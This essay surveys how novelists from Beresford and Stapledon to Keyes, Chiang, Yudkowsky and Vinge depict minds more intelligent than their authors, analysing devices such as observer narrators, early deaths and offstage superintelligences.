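That was close to Yudkowsky's own solution. In the next chapter, Harry keeps Voldemort talking while drawing a thread of spider silk from the tip of his wand and looping it around the followers' necks. He changes the silk into carbon nanotubes, which are stronger and sharper than steel wire, and then shrinks the loops. Yudkowsky had foreshadowed this in the book's opening, a few cryptic lines about a glint of silver in the moonlight and falling black robes.

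Pooling helped the chess network that learned from amateurs, and it can help with a puzzle like this one. If 1,400 readers made a serious attempt, each with an independent one-in-500 chance of finding a workable plan, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (499/500)<sup>1400</sup>, or about 94 per cent. But pooling doesn't help if the problem is beyond every reader.

The exam was not a very hard test of this, because within minutes of seeing the question, readers suggested using threads to cut. Yudkowsky also asked people to work alone, so the exam mostly shows that a large group will find what some of its members can find individually. When the mathematician Timothy Gowers opened an unsolved problem to anyone on his blog in 2009, 27 people wrote 800 comments in 37 days, building on one another's suggestions, and he became confident that they had solved it and a harder problem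 too. A novelist who wanted a crowd to stand in for one better mind would do well to copy Gowers's method.

Someone also has to judge whether a crowd's solution works. In a discussion titled *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, one reader would have ruled Harry's threads unworkable, because they took too long to place and somebody would have noticed them. As the author, Yudkowsky could rule that they worked, and he did. Another reader found Harry's victory satisfying in the sense that "we, the fandom, have passed the test", but otherwise unnatural, because Harry goes abruptly from despair to flawlessly executing a perfect plan.

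The most common complaint was that Voldemort, who is supposed to be cleverer and far more experienced than Harry, takes Harry's clothes but leaves him his wand. One reader defended him, arguing that as far as Voldemort knew, Harry could not do magic silently with his wand lowered, so the mistake is obvious only in hindsight. In response to the complaint, Yudkowsky asked readers about a rewrite in which one of Voldemort's followers paralyses Harry. He has since said that Voldemort's biggest mistake was to bring in 36 followers he had not seen for ten years, and that the real character would never have done it.

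This problem is hard to avoid when an author writes a contest between two superior minds. For readers to be able to solve the hero's problem, the villain must have overlooked something that readers can see. Better precautions make the villain more convincing but leave the hero fewer ways out, and the same author has to think of both the precautions and the way out.

Magic can also make a puzzle unfair. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the hostile pseudonymous reviewer su3su2u1 complains that many of the proposed answers, and Yudkowsky's own, depended on magic whose rules the book had never made clear. Harry could not transform air, for instance, and one reader in the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* thread could not tell in advance whether he could transform his own wand. Niven faced the same difficulty in his science-fiction detective stories. In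 an afterword quoted in *Larry Niven on Science Fiction Mysteries* (Kirtley, 2009), he asks how a reader can rule out time travel or invisible killers, and says he can offer a fair puzzle only "with great difficulty". The complaint is fair about the details, but the rules were evidently clear enough for many people to find the answer.

### A real game and an imaginary one

An author can also borrow decisions from people who are better at making them. In 1938 the novelist Yasunari Kawabata reported for a newspaper on the last match of Shūsai, an old master of the board game Go, against a younger challenger. Kawabata later turned the match into a novel, *The Master of Go*, and he did not need to be good at Go to include masterly play in it. The master's feelings about the game are his interpretation, but the moves are real, and a strong player can study the ones that decided the match.

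Iain M. Banks could not borrow from real matches in *The Player of Games* (1988), because he invented its central game. His hero, Gurgeh, travels from the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilisation, to an empire that chooses its emperor through an enormously complicated game called Azad. Banks describes the boards, the mood of the matches and the players' styles, but he never works out the rules, so readers can't judge whether Gurgeh's moves are good.

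Writers are often told to leave out the working. LitReactor's *It's Made Of SCIENCE* (2013) advises them to concentrate on "the conclusion, not the equation". In *Jurassic Park*, a mathematician explains the failure of a dinosaur park by saying that life finds a way. This explains nothing, but readers do not mind because they are interested in the dinosaurs. Saying more can make a story less believable. In the film *G.I. Joe: The Rise of Cobra*, sinking ice crushes an underwater base, which is an obvious mistake because ice floats.

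In an online discussion about writing characters smarter than oneself, one reader wrote that he hated this method and could always tell when an author was using it. He accepted *The Master of Go* because its match was real, but rejected *The Player of Games* because Banks had not worked out its game, Azad, in any detail. Another participant, evidently Yudkowsky, said that fictional supergeniuses always felt "empty and hollow" to him and that this feeling led him to write his Harry Potter book.

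A third participant replied that it depends on what the story is about. Readers of a story about chess will miss the moves if they are left out, but may not if chess is only the setting. This is a good defence of Banks. Gurgeh gradually discovers that his way of playing expresses the society he comes from, and that the emperor's expresses the empire. Readers can follow and judge that conflict without knowing what any of the pieces do. But the participant admitted that readers who care a great deal about intelligence will take any story with a supergenius to be partly about intelligence, and will feel cheated.

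Most people who read *The Master of Go* cannot judge its moves either. They trust that an expert could, much as they trust Banks that Gurgeh is playing well, and they have better reason to trust Kawabata. But Kawabata could only write about a game that somebody had already played. If Banks had invented all the rules of Azad and written out the final match, he would have had to find the winning moves himself, and Gurgeh would have played about as well as Banks could after a few months' practice.

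## Enhanced humans, from The Hampdenshire Wonder to "Understand"

Sherlock Holmes and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter are at most somewhat cleverer than the men who wrote them. Other authors have written about a person who is supposed to be as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes. In an essay for Literary Hub, the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang says most people consider J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) the first such book.

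Beresford dealt with Campbell's objection half a century before Campbell put it to Vinge. His narrator, an unnamed journalist, admits halfway through that he once planned to write the history of the child's mind. Henry Challis, a rich landowner and scholar, talked him out of it by pointing out that no living man was intelligent enough to do it, and suggested that he write down what he and others had witnessed. The book therefore has an observer narrator, one who is less intelligent than the mind he describes and reports it from outside. Dr Watson plays the same role for Holmes, but Holmes explains himself to Watson afterwards, while Beresford's child explains himself fully only once, to people who can't follow.

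### Victor Stott in the library

In Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder*, Victor Stott is a cricketer's son with an enormous head who hardly ever speaks. At four and a half, in Challis's library, he reads a many-volume English dictionary in two days and then the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in three weeks, working from nine in the morning until a quarter to six every day. That edition has roughly 40 million words, so he must read about 3,600 words a minute, some fifteen times as fast as an ordinary adult. This is weak superhumanity, which Beresford could depict just by asserting it.

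When he has finished reading, Victor dismisses the encyclopaedia as elementary patchwork and talks for six hours about his own theory of the world. No character can report what he said. Challis's secretary, Lewes, spends the time looking for faults. Challis understands less than a tenth, hates what he does understand and lets himself forget the rest, and the narrator hears about it from him years later. In an epilogue, Challis explains that he had glimpsed an end to all knowledge, after which nobody would have a reason to do anything, but this conveys his own mood more than a theory.

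The narrator later goes for walks with Victor and writes down a few of his remarks. In one, Victor calls pure deduction from a single premise an act of creation, "outside the scope of human reasoning." The narrator suspects there is some wisdom in this but warns that his notes are "horribly confused." The warning helps Beresford, because readers can blame the notes when a remark doesn't sound deep and still credit Victor with the ones that do.

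One of Victor's remarks needs no such protection. A severely disabled boy in the village has noticed that he and Victor both have very large heads, and wants Victor for a playmate. Victor, who has just been leafing through the narrator's philosophy books, says that Hegel has the same limitations as this boy, who concludes from a likeness that he and Victor are the same kind of creature. The joke may be unfair to Hegel, but readers can see that it is clever, and Beresford could write it, because it is clever on a human scale.

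Victor also does arithmetic that readers can check, when he answers the local education committee's questions to avoid attending the village school. A flustered headmaster asks for the square root of 226, probably meaning 225, and Victor replies at once that it is 15.03329 to five places. A grocer asks the price of seven pounds of sugar at 2¾ pence a pound, and Victor gives it in shillings as 1.60416. Correctly rounded, the answers would be 15.03330 and 1.60417, but Victor stops after the fifth decimal, as a person doing long division by hand might. He also gives the atomic weight of uranium as 238.5, the accepted figure in 1911; today's is 238.03. Beresford could have found everything that impresses the committee in a reference book or worked it out with a pencil.

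Victor makes few decisions, and the most important is a failure to act. Chiang points out that Victor does nothing after Challis warns him that people who can't appreciate him may resort to force. For one summer Victor uses the narrator as a bodyguard against the disabled boy, but he makes no other arrangement when the narrator drifts away. In October, aged about eight, Victor drowns in a shallow pond. The narrator, who has never seen him stumble, is sure that somebody pushed him in and held him down, and suspects either the boy or a clergyman whom Victor had humiliated.

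Readers can easily think of a better plan, such as staying near an adult. Beresford excuses Victor's lapse in advance by having Challis say that people are geese and hens to Victor and that he can't understand their weaknesses. The lapse therefore fits the character, but it also means that a mind Challis places thousands of years ahead of ours is bad at something most eight-year-olds can do.

Victor leaves nothing behind except his effect on the witnesses. Challis goes to Rome and then to China to get away from the memory of that afternoon. The narrator comes to feel sick at the sight of a book and starts having visions. These reactions are vivid, and the novel relies mostly on them to convey Victor's intelligence, but a sufficiently forceful crank might have produced them too.

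### Odd John's inventions

A superhuman has to be more practical than Victor to get anything done, and the hero of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) is. Stapledon, an English philosopher and novelist, has his narrator mention Victor Stott as a real case, and Chiang finds it tempting to read the book as a reply to Beresford in which the hero avoids Victor's mistakes.

The narrator is again an unnamed journalist, whom the hero, John Wainwright, calls Fido. When Fido says he will write John's biography, on the grounds that a cat may look at a king, John answers, "Yes, but can it really see the king?"

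Readers can follow John's thinking while he is small. At about five he tells his mother that it is stupid to count in tens, because twelve divides evenly into thirds and quarters and ten doesn't. Early in 1915 he asks how far you would have to go in a straight line to get back to where you started. In 1917 Einstein published a model of the universe in which that question has an answer. Soon after the First World War, John also predicts that a boom will give way to a slump so bad that people will wonder whether civilisation is collapsing.

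Stapledon, writing in the 1930s, knew about both the physics and the slump, and he gave John other people's ideas a few years early. This is much like Doyle's trick of working backwards from the answer. It can put a character ahead of 1915 or 1921, but not ahead of the year in which the author is writing.

Stapledon shows John's decisions in detail, including bad ones. John picks a fight with a much bigger boy to test himself. He burgles houses for money and independence. When a policeman who had been his friend catches him hanging by his fingertips from the timbers of a rich man's house, John stabs him. Years later he blames the episode on his childishness. After the burglaries, he turns to inventing household gadgets, with Fido as his agent, and to speculating on the stock market.

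John's inventions show the limits of what Stapledon could invent, since he could describe a successful device only if he could think of one himself. Fido describes a wool-winder, a trouser pocket that unclips, a parsley cutter and a brush for sweeping corners, which are among John's minor successes and failures. The great successes are in use all over Europe and America, but Fido can't name them, for private reasons connected with John's family, and asks readers to use their imagination.

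The novel treats John's finances the same way, showing his failures in detail but not how he succeeds. Fido tells in full how John lost money for six months and how a common swindler took him in. By the time John makes a fortune, Fido is no longer involved and has "no knowledge of the principles on which he went to work."

By his early twenties John has gathered about twenty young superhumans on an island in the Pacific. There Fido nearly gives up, writing that he has tried again and again to plan a proper study of the colony but that the task is beyond his powers. The colonists mostly talk by telepathy, so he sees people working quietly in a garden who suddenly all laugh at once.

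Their most important debate follows the same pattern. One of them designs a ray that could destroy a battleship forty miles away, and another, Shên Kuo, argues against building it. He says that resistance would bring the whole human race down on them, that they would have to conquer the world to get any peace, and that ten years of slaughter would leave the young colonists unfit for the spiritual work they were fighting to protect. The argument is good, but an ordinary thoughtful person could have made it. The colonists then sit in silence for many hours and agree with him, and Fido is in no position to report any superhuman thinking that took place.

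Fido suggests an obvious alternative, that the colonists disperse and go home. John replies, "I cannot explain," adding only that governments would persecute them and that they can no longer live apart. Stapledon uses the gap between the two minds to avoid justifying a decision that readers might otherwise question. He does the same with the colonists' morals. They kill a Polynesian woman after taking an embryo from her for research, and Fido's indignation passes quickly. Readers cannot tell whether the killing reflects a higher morality or plain ruthlessness, just as they could not tell Deep Blue from RandomBlue by one strange move.

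The crews of six warships fail to arrest the colonists because John can cloud their minds. When hired killers follow, the colonists hold them off for some days and then, Fido believes, blow up their own power station. The island sinks with everyone on it.

### Dying young or turning ordinary

Chiang argues that these deaths solve a problem for the author. If Victor had lived, Beresford would have had to show what such a person does as an adult. Chiang finds later writers avoiding the problem in much the same way. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and John Taine's *Seeds of Life*, men who have become vastly more intelligent plan to conquer humanity, but die or revert to a lower form before they can begin. In Stapledon's *Odd John*, John finds older superhumans who have had little effect on the world because they prefer to hide. Chiang considers this a workable solution but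 a less interesting one, and Stapledon eventually kills John too.

Asked what will become of Victor, Lewes, the sceptic in Beresford's novel, says of infant prodigies that "Most of them die young," while the others "develop into ordinary commonplace men." He means this as a comment on nature, but these two outcomes cover most of the endings in Chiang's list.

The hero's death also serves a purpose that Chiang does not mention. Both novels are set in the England of their first readers, who knew that no superhuman was running it. If the hero had lived and kept acting, the story would soon have contradicted the newspapers. Stapledon has to make the British government silence the press and John's victims lose their memories, and even then he can't keep the colony going past December 1933.

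Some authors let the superior person live and win. In Gordon R. Dickson's *The R-Master* (1973), according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence*, a drug boosts a man's mind and he transforms the world's government. The author then has to say what government a superior mind would create.

An early death also leaves readers unsure whether the intelligence would ever have amounted to anything. Chiang has that doubt about Victor, who seems too detached to do much. Reversal avoids this problem if the character has time to accomplish something first. The method can be crude. In Bertram Atkey's "Slave of the Pit" (1921), a blow on the head turns a dull labourer into something like a genius, and a second blow turns him back. In the best-known story of this kind, the reversal is the hero's main discovery.

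### Charlie Gordon's progress reports

Daniel Keyes published "Flowers for Algernon" in 1959 and expanded it into a novel in 1966. Charlie Gordon, who has an IQ of 68 and sweeps floors for a living, undergoes an operation that is supposed to triple his intelligence. Surgeons have already tried it on a mouse called Algernon. The story consists of the progress reports that Charlie's doctors ask him to write.

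Keyes has Charlie tell his own story instead of using an observer, so the prose has to show the change in him. His first reports are short and badly misspelled. When he learns about punctuation, he is so pleased that he scatters marks all over the page. His sentences then grow longer, his spelling improves, and he begins to notice things about other people. Readers see his thinking directly, which neither Beresford nor Stapledon allowed.

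"Flowers for Algernon" works because Charlie starts so low. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes beginning with an animal or a person of low intelligence as a way to keep the later, higher intelligence from being hopelessly out of reach. Taken literally, tripling Charlie's intelligence would raise his IQ from 68 to 204, and an author with an IQ of 136 would be above him for half of that rise. IQ points don't measure equal steps in ability, and no test measures 204 reliably, but the rough proportion helps explain how Keyes could write about half of Charlie's rise by imagining someone less able than himself.

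For much of this time, the reader is smarter than Charlie. He cheerfully reports that when somebody at work does something silly, the others say he has pulled a Charlie Gordon, and they all laugh. He believes they are his friends. Readers see at once that they are mocking him, and he later sees it too. Having understood more than Charlie did, readers are readier to believe that a mind could understand more than they do. This is the kind of trust that Campbell described in his letter to Simak.

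Charlie's peak is brief. Ryan Berger's *The Rat Race* (Reactor, 2024) discusses a scene in which Professor Nemur, who leads the experiment, explains to other scientists what may have caused Charlie's original disability. Charlie asks about a researcher who has just published a different theory in the *Hindu Journal of Psychopathology*. Nobody else has read the article because it hasn't been translated into English. Charlie is furious and decides that Nemur and his colleague are frauds.

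Keyes made up the journal, the article and the theory, so Charlie is right in the way Holmes is right about Afghanistan. Readers who can't judge the biochemistry can still see that a scientist who reads many languages will know things his rivals don't. The scene shows that Charlie is extraordinarily well read, though a few good translators could have matched his reading between them. It also shows him being unkind. Berger sees a small man trying to dominate people who used to look down on him, and Keyes could write that part convincingly because a writer doesn't need to be a genius to imagine one with a grudge.

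Charlie's main achievement is a paper proving that artificially raised intelligence fades, and that larger increases fade faster. Keyes gives the paper's conclusion but not its reasoning. Readers still see the conclusion confirmed, first in the mouse and then in Charlie's own reports, as his vocabulary shrinks and his misspellings return. His decline also makes his earlier brilliance more convincing, because even readers who were not impressed by it at the time will notice when he can no longer read his own paper.

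The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the glimpse of genius in Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" "surprisingly convincing". I agree, partly because Keyes does not claim too much for Charlie, who at his best is a brilliant, overworked and lonely scientist. Some real people have been close to that.

Thomas M. Disch's *Camp Concentration* (1968) is a harder case, because its diarist, the poet Louis Sacchetti, starts out highly intelligent. The United States government gives prisoners a drug that makes them geniuses and then kills them, and Sacchetti's journal becomes richer and more difficult as his mind expands. Difficult prose is only a weak sign of intelligence, since anyone can write it. Disch also includes long philosophical arguments, which readers can judge, and as Berger points out, Sacchetti keeps losing them to a scientist named Skilliman. Disch had to think of both men's arguments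 himself, so Sacchetti could not argue much better than Disch could.

### "Understand" and the view from inside

Chiang had tried the hardest version of the problem long before he wrote about Beresford. His story "Understand" (1991) is a first-person, present-tense account by a man whose intelligence passes the human level early on and keeps rising. Leon Greco, a hologram designer, has severe brain damage. According to the plot summary on David's Book World, doctors treat him with hormone K, which repairs neurons and raises the patient's intelligence in proportion to the damage repaired. Leon's damage was worse than any other patient's, so he becomes far more intelligent than any human has ever been.

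Chiang gave up both protections that earlier writers had used. He has no confused journalist to blame for a muddled report, and he lets Leon stay far above the reader instead of bringing him down after a short peak. To convey Leon's intelligence, Chiang relies mainly on an invented language, Leon's ability to see patterns everywhere, and an equally intelligent opponent.

Leon finds existing languages too clumsy for his thoughts, so he designs a new one, based on a fresh analysis of logic and able to express all of mathematics. Readers never see a word of it. They learn its purpose and roughly what it resembles through ordinary English, one of the languages Leon finds inadequate. He also begins a poem in ten languages, and says that if he finished it, it would be comparable to Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* multiplied by Pound's *Cantos*. The comparison is funny and conveys the poem's scale without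 Chiang having to write it.

Chiang handles pattern perception similarly. Leon looks at a field of knowledge, or at his own mind, and sees the structure underlying all of it. He says the structure is beautiful but describes it too generally for readers to check, so they have to take his word for it. The reviewer at David's Book World thinks Chiang gets the balance right, giving enough of Leon's projects to convey their flavour but not enough to become tedious. That is a fair account of the technique, because a few confident sentences about an incomprehensible project are exciting, but ten pages of them would make readers wonder whether there was anything behind them.

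Other parts of the story do show intelligence. Early on, Leon works out what the authorities want from him and stays ahead of them, in steps that readers can follow and compare with what they would have done. Later he notices odd price movements in a few of his shares and finds that the companies' letters rearrange to spell GRECO, which is how another patient, Reynolds, announces himself. The puzzle is neat, but someone who writes crosswords could easily have devised it.

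Reynolds gives Chiang a way to show how strong Leon is. A superhuman surrounded by ordinary people wins every time, and readers soon can't tell a difficult victory from an easy one, but Leon has to struggle against an equal. Readers can also understand why the two men are in conflict. Reynolds wants to use his abilities to save the world, while Leon wants to keep understanding things for their own sake, and each is in the other's way.

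They fight by trying to damage each other's minds and bodies with signals and gestures, and for several pages readers can tell only that one man has attacked and the other has found a defence. Readers can follow how the final blow works. Reynolds says a single word, "Understand", and Leon realises that it is a trigger. Reynolds has planted a series of perceptions in Leon's memory, each harmless on its own, which now combine into a command that destroys Leon when he works out what it is.

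Chiang explains the design of this trap well enough for any reader to see why a defence that inspects each item separately would miss it, and why a man who can't stop understanding things would be its ideal victim. But he does not say what the perceptions were, or how any set of memories could kill a person. He supplies an idea that a clever human could have, and asserts the superhuman engineering needed to carry it out. He does this throughout the story, and it works better than Stapledon's handling of John's business career because each assertion appears near a piece of real ingenuity.

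Chiang's "Understand", like Beresford's novel, ends with the death of its superhuman protagonist, though Chiang's essay on Beresford does not mention the parallel. Reynolds survives and will presumably go on to save the world, but the story ends before Chiang has to explain how. In a later story, "The Evolution of Human Science", Chiang kept the superior minds out of sight altogether.

### Harris's objection

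James Wallace Harris (2025), who writes the blog Classics of Science Fiction, read Chiang's essay and thought Campbell's remark to Vinge was silly. Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945, so Harris saw no reason why a writer should need first-hand experience of superintelligence. Campbell had also published *Slan* and many other stories about superhuman minds. Harris adds that we routinely describe minds unlike our own, and cites *An Immense World*, in which the science journalist Ed Yong explains how different animals perceive their surroundings. We can study a dog's senses and work out what it notices, even if we can't imagine being one. Harris proposes treating a superhuman the same way, by asking what it can perceive and what it does with its perceptions.

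The comparison with space travel doesn't quite work, because an author can describe a rocket without building one but has to come up with a brilliant argument to write it out in full. This limits authors only in the parts of a superior mind that they spell out, which is why Beresford, Stapledon and Chiang all spell out so little.

The argument from the senses is stronger. A writer could make good use of a heroine with a fourth type of colour receptor, one of Harris's examples of an unusual ability that some people already have. She might spot at a glance that a forger has repaired a painting, and readers would understand how without being able to picture the colour. But seeing more doesn't make her more intelligent, and an author who knows what a detective can see still has to work out what the detective will conclude from it.

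Most of Harris's other examples are modest. He mentions the healthier, brighter children of Greg Bear's *Darwin's Radio*, the genetically selected job-seekers of the film *Gattaca*, and Charlie Gordon, who in his view reaches only the maximum of existing human abilities. In Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, genetic engineering reduces people's need for sleep. Even someone who never slept would have only 24 waking hours a day instead of 16, or 50% more, whereas a character who solves an author's week-long problem in three seconds is 48,000 times faster. Harris says that writers need to imagine only "slight enhancements to our species", and he finds the transformed humans of Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and *2001* "almost impossible to imagine". He and Campbell therefore hold fairly similar views on strong superhumanity.

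A story can be about a superior mind without depicting one, so the fact that Campbell had already printed such stories settles little. In 1945 he serialised *The World of Null-A*, van Vogt's novel about a hero with a superior form of logic. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes this hero's leaps of reasoning as often incomprehensible and "on the face of it rather silly". It adds that in many stories about supermen and mutants "we have to take the intelligence on trust", and that surprisingly few give a good idea of what a superior intelligence would feel like or even look like.

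Harris is still right that "you can't write this story" is false as a general rule. People have written it many times, and Keyes wrote it very well. Harris's comparison with dogs also survives the objections. He thinks a dog may not comprehend a human reading a book, but surely understands a lot about us in its own way and might even notice things we miss. A dog's biography of its owner could accurately describe when he comes home, what mood he is in and whom he dislikes, but it couldn't usefully explain why he sits for hours looking at sheets of paper. Stapledon seems to have had something like this in mind when he named his narrator Fido, though John assures the narrator that the name comes from a Greek word for "brilliant".

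## Vinge's novels and other stories that keep the superior mind out of sight

Stapledon's Fido lived alongside superhumans he failed to understand, but the people in Vinge's novels usually arrive after the superior minds have gone, or live where such minds cannot exist. In comments he added in 2003 to his 1993 essay on the Singularity, Vinge suggested sorting modern space adventures by how their authors deal with superhuman machines. He said science-fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that such machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

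Vinge described to Blaschke the same year some of the tricks that allow a story about "human-size characters". An enormous disaster can knock civilisation back to a level of technology an author can describe. Superhuman minds may not have come along yet, or something may forcibly keep them out of the story.

Vinge used several of them himself. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he says the Singularity is present in his novel *The Peace War* (1984), but "far offstage". *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in a near-future California that has not yet reached the Singularity, though SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* notes that a mysterious character called Rabbit may be an AI. Two of his other novels come closer to depicting the superhuman minds themselves.

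### An empty Earth

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), time stands still inside invented spheres called bobbles, so someone who spends ten thousand years in one comes out no older. People whose bobbles open after a certain date in the twenty-third century find that everyone else on Earth has disappeared.

Yelén and Marta Korolev have been collecting these stragglers for fifty million years, skipping over most of that time in bobbles. They hope to rebuild civilisation and eventually reach a Singularity of their own. Then somebody tampers with their computers, and Marta is left outside when the others jump forward. She dies alone on a deserted planet. Yelén asks Wil Brierson, the only survivor who has solved crimes, to find out who did it. Brierson questions the suspects about the murder and about why the human race vanished. Some suspect that aliens killed everybody, and others that humanity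 turned into something greater and left.

Vinge solves the murder but leaves the disappearance unexplained. For the murder, he could work as Doyle did, choosing the answer first and then planting clues to it. He also had an answer for the disappearance, but he said no human could describe it, so he planted clues that lead only as far as the Singularity.

The best of these clues are the travellers' own possessions. Those who left earliest have roughly the technology of the late twenty-first century, while those who left later have medicine that prevents ageing, machines they control by thought, and personal arsenals larger than those of twentieth-century countries. Even among these "high-techs", a slight difference in departure date makes a large difference in equipment. Readers can put the travellers in order and ask what somebody who stayed a few years longer could have done, so Vinge had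 to invent only the technology he could imagine.

The gap of fifty million years also helps Vinge. Little remains on Earth for Brierson to admire, so Vinge does not have to design the last things people built. In Arbital's example of the alien machine, by contrast, the people who found it could at least admire its pipes and cables.

An empty Earth does not by itself favour a Singularity over an alien attack, because both would leave the planet equally empty. A reader who gives the Singularity a 25 per cent chance and an attack 75 per cent should keep those figures after finding nobody there. But rapidly accelerating technology is more likely just before a Singularity than just before an attack. If it is twice as likely, the chance of a Singularity rises to 40 per cent (0.5 / 1.25). The human technology that Vinge describes is therefore stronger evidence of a superhuman mind than the absence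 of people.

Another survivor, Della Lu, has spent most of nine thousand years exploring the galaxy alone. She found two other civilisations that had vanished in much the same way, but no proof of the cause. Three disappearances suggest a law of nature more strongly than one does, though an alien enemy could also have caused all three.

### The Zones of Thought

Vinge separates his characters from the superhumans by time in *Marooned in Realtime* and by distance in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In the later novel, the laws of physics vary with distance from the centre of the galaxy and limit how intelligent anything can be.

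| Zone, from the centre outwards | What can think there | Faster-than-light travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Nothing as intelligent as a human | No |
| Slow Zone, which contains Earth | People, but no truly conscious machines | No |
| Beyond | People and conscious machines, but no fully superhuman minds | Yes |
| Transcend | Superhuman minds, known as Powers | Yes |

Vinge told Lightspeed that the Zones were his attempt to get around the limits the Singularity imposes on writers. They let him set several kinds of science fiction in one universe at the same time. Without them, he would have had to arrange the stories as a history, with each kind becoming possible and then obsolete as technology improved.

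A civilisation in the Beyond that wants to become superhuman can move outwards into the Transcend. The critic John Clute (2020) describes civilisations doing this, in an *Introduction* to the novel, and "disappearing from the realms of story beneath them." Those who stay behind have fast ships, thousands of alien neighbours and ordinary motives, so Vinge can write about them. Clute traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had been making everybody stupid.

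Vinge treated the Zones as a storytelling device, not a prediction. He told Blaschke they were a "gimmick" and "a very tunable restriction on progress", and told Lightspeed they were "a magical assumption". In Raymond McCauley's *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), he says they are "just a fiction to make these stories possible". The restriction is tunable in that Vinge can make a ship's computers cleverer or stupider by moving the ship.

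He can do the same to the crew. Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone, once joined an expedition towards the galactic centre, where its captain expected to find advanced civilisations. The ships lost contact one by one, some after computer failures and others after gross incompetence. The survivors guessed that a common component was failing, but they had actually reached the edge of the Unthinking Depths. Pham remembers "staggering around at about IQ 60" and fooling with the life-support system, which probably killed them.

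Readers who have looked down on Pham in this state can more easily believe that a Power might look down on him at his best. Charlie Gordon's early reports in "Flowers for Algernon" have a similar effect.

Vinge set the next novel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), entirely in the Slow Zone. He told the science-fiction periodical Prometheus (1999) that a superhuman mind entering that region would die, suspend operations or become dumber. The characters know only that some of the great hopes of our own century, such as superhuman machines, failed thousands of years ago. Readers of the earlier book know more than the characters, an advantage Vinge could give them without needing a superior mind. They know why those hopes failed and that the story takes place close to the boundary with the Beyond. As the SF Encyclopedia points out, the human travellers finally choose the wrong direction.

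Prometheus asked whether the book's pessimism about societies stuck in the Slow Zone was realistic or a storytelling device. Vinge thought it was some of each. He suspected that if computer hardware stopped improving, even a rich society full of sensible people might not be able to last forever, though he hoped he was wrong. The novelist Jo Walton, in *A Finite Future* (2011), calls the Singularity "completely kooky", but she thinks Vinge's belief in it made him think hard about how to have people flying around in spaceships.

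### Go-betweens, messages and damage

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, researchers from a human civilisation called Straumli Realm travel just inside the Transcend to explore a five-billion-year-old archive. They wake a hostile Power, which others come to call the Blight. One ship escapes with some of the researchers' children and a Countermeasure that can stop the Blight. It lands at the bottom of the Beyond, and the rest of the novel is a race to reach it.

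The landing place gives the human characters a chance. Advanced machines work worse the closer they get to the Slow Zone, so the Blight has to chase its enemies into the region where it is least intelligent. A librarian called Ravna and a few companions never have to outwit a Power at full strength, so Vinge does not need to explain how they could.

In a discussion of *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge*, one participant remarks that the Powers are relatively inscrutable and that Vinge avoids saying what they are doing. Vinge mostly describes them through others. Scholars in the Beyond study the Powers in a field called Applied Theology, but the characters have learned only a few generalities from it. Some Powers are malevolent, some playful and some indifferent, and nearly all have better things to do than exterminate lesser creatures.

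Pham Nuwen is the closest link to the Powers. A Power called Old One has him rebuilt from the wreckage of his ship to serve as its agent, and it pours information into his head as it dies. In an early draft, Ravna's companion was an alien named Yrdnalf Scrubscooey. Vinge explains in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that this version was "unacceptably weak", and that replacing the alien with Pham gave him a direct witness to the nature of the Powers. Pham can plausibly be vague about what he witnesses because his memory is damaged, he is not sure that his past is real, and he can't fully understand what Old One has put into him.

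Vinge also includes messages from the Net, a communication system linking millions of civilisations, which cynics call the Net of a Million Lies. The senders argue about what the Blight is and how it spreads. Some conclude that it spreads through humans and that somebody may have created humans for the purpose. Believers in this theory, who have misread the evidence, then destroy Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. Vinge did not need to know how a Power thinks to write their messages, because he could draw on what he had seen of people being wrong on a computer network by 1992.

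The Blight appears mainly through the damage it does. Walton observes in *All Right, One Quest, but Never Another* (Reactor, 2011) that where a lesser writer would bring in a man with a gun, Vinge has the Blight "destroy something big". The destruction keeps up the tension very well, but it is better evidence of power than of intelligence, since a large enough asteroid could destroy many of the same things.

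Readers learn more from a quieter report by a trader who passed through Straumli Realm after the takeover. The trader says that certain officials had changed, as if they were "somebody's, um, fingers." Neither the trader nor Vinge could explain how anyone could use a person as a finger, but readers can picture a room of people who have stopped acting separately, and they will suspect that a single mind is responsible.

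### The Blight's point of view

At the beginning of the book, Vinge (1992) breaks his practice of keeping the superior mind out of sight. He opens by asking how to describe what is happening and answers that "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." But a few pages later, he describes it from the Blight's point of view.

Vinge had doubts about this at the time. About a quarter of his manuscript was hidden notes to himself, which he published in an annotated edition in 1993. Next to this passage he had written "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV", followed by "too bad!"

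In this scene, the newborn Power discovers from an inventory that the humans have loaded something important onto a frigate, which is now escaping. Its only weapon is a communications laser too weak to melt steel. It plays the laser over the ship's hull until the light disturbs a sensor on the engine. The jump will fail if the ship's computer ignores the fault, so the computer checks outside for the cause and receives more laser light, which activates a backdoor in its software.

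The plan is clever, but readers can follow every step, and a computer science professor like Vinge could think of it. Vinge makes it superhuman by having everything happen very fast. He writes that the Power changes more in ten seconds than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years. Taken literally, that is over thirty billion times our pace, so five milliseconds would equal about five years of human progress.

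The Power nevertheless fails to save the frigate, which is destroying itself in a spoiled jump. Vinge makes the failure believable with physical limits that more intelligence would not overcome. The Power is nearly a light-second away, so no instruction can reach the ship in the five milliseconds that remain. Its agents aboard run on such poor hardware that they are less intelligent than people, and no software can interrupt the mechanical process already under way in the engine.

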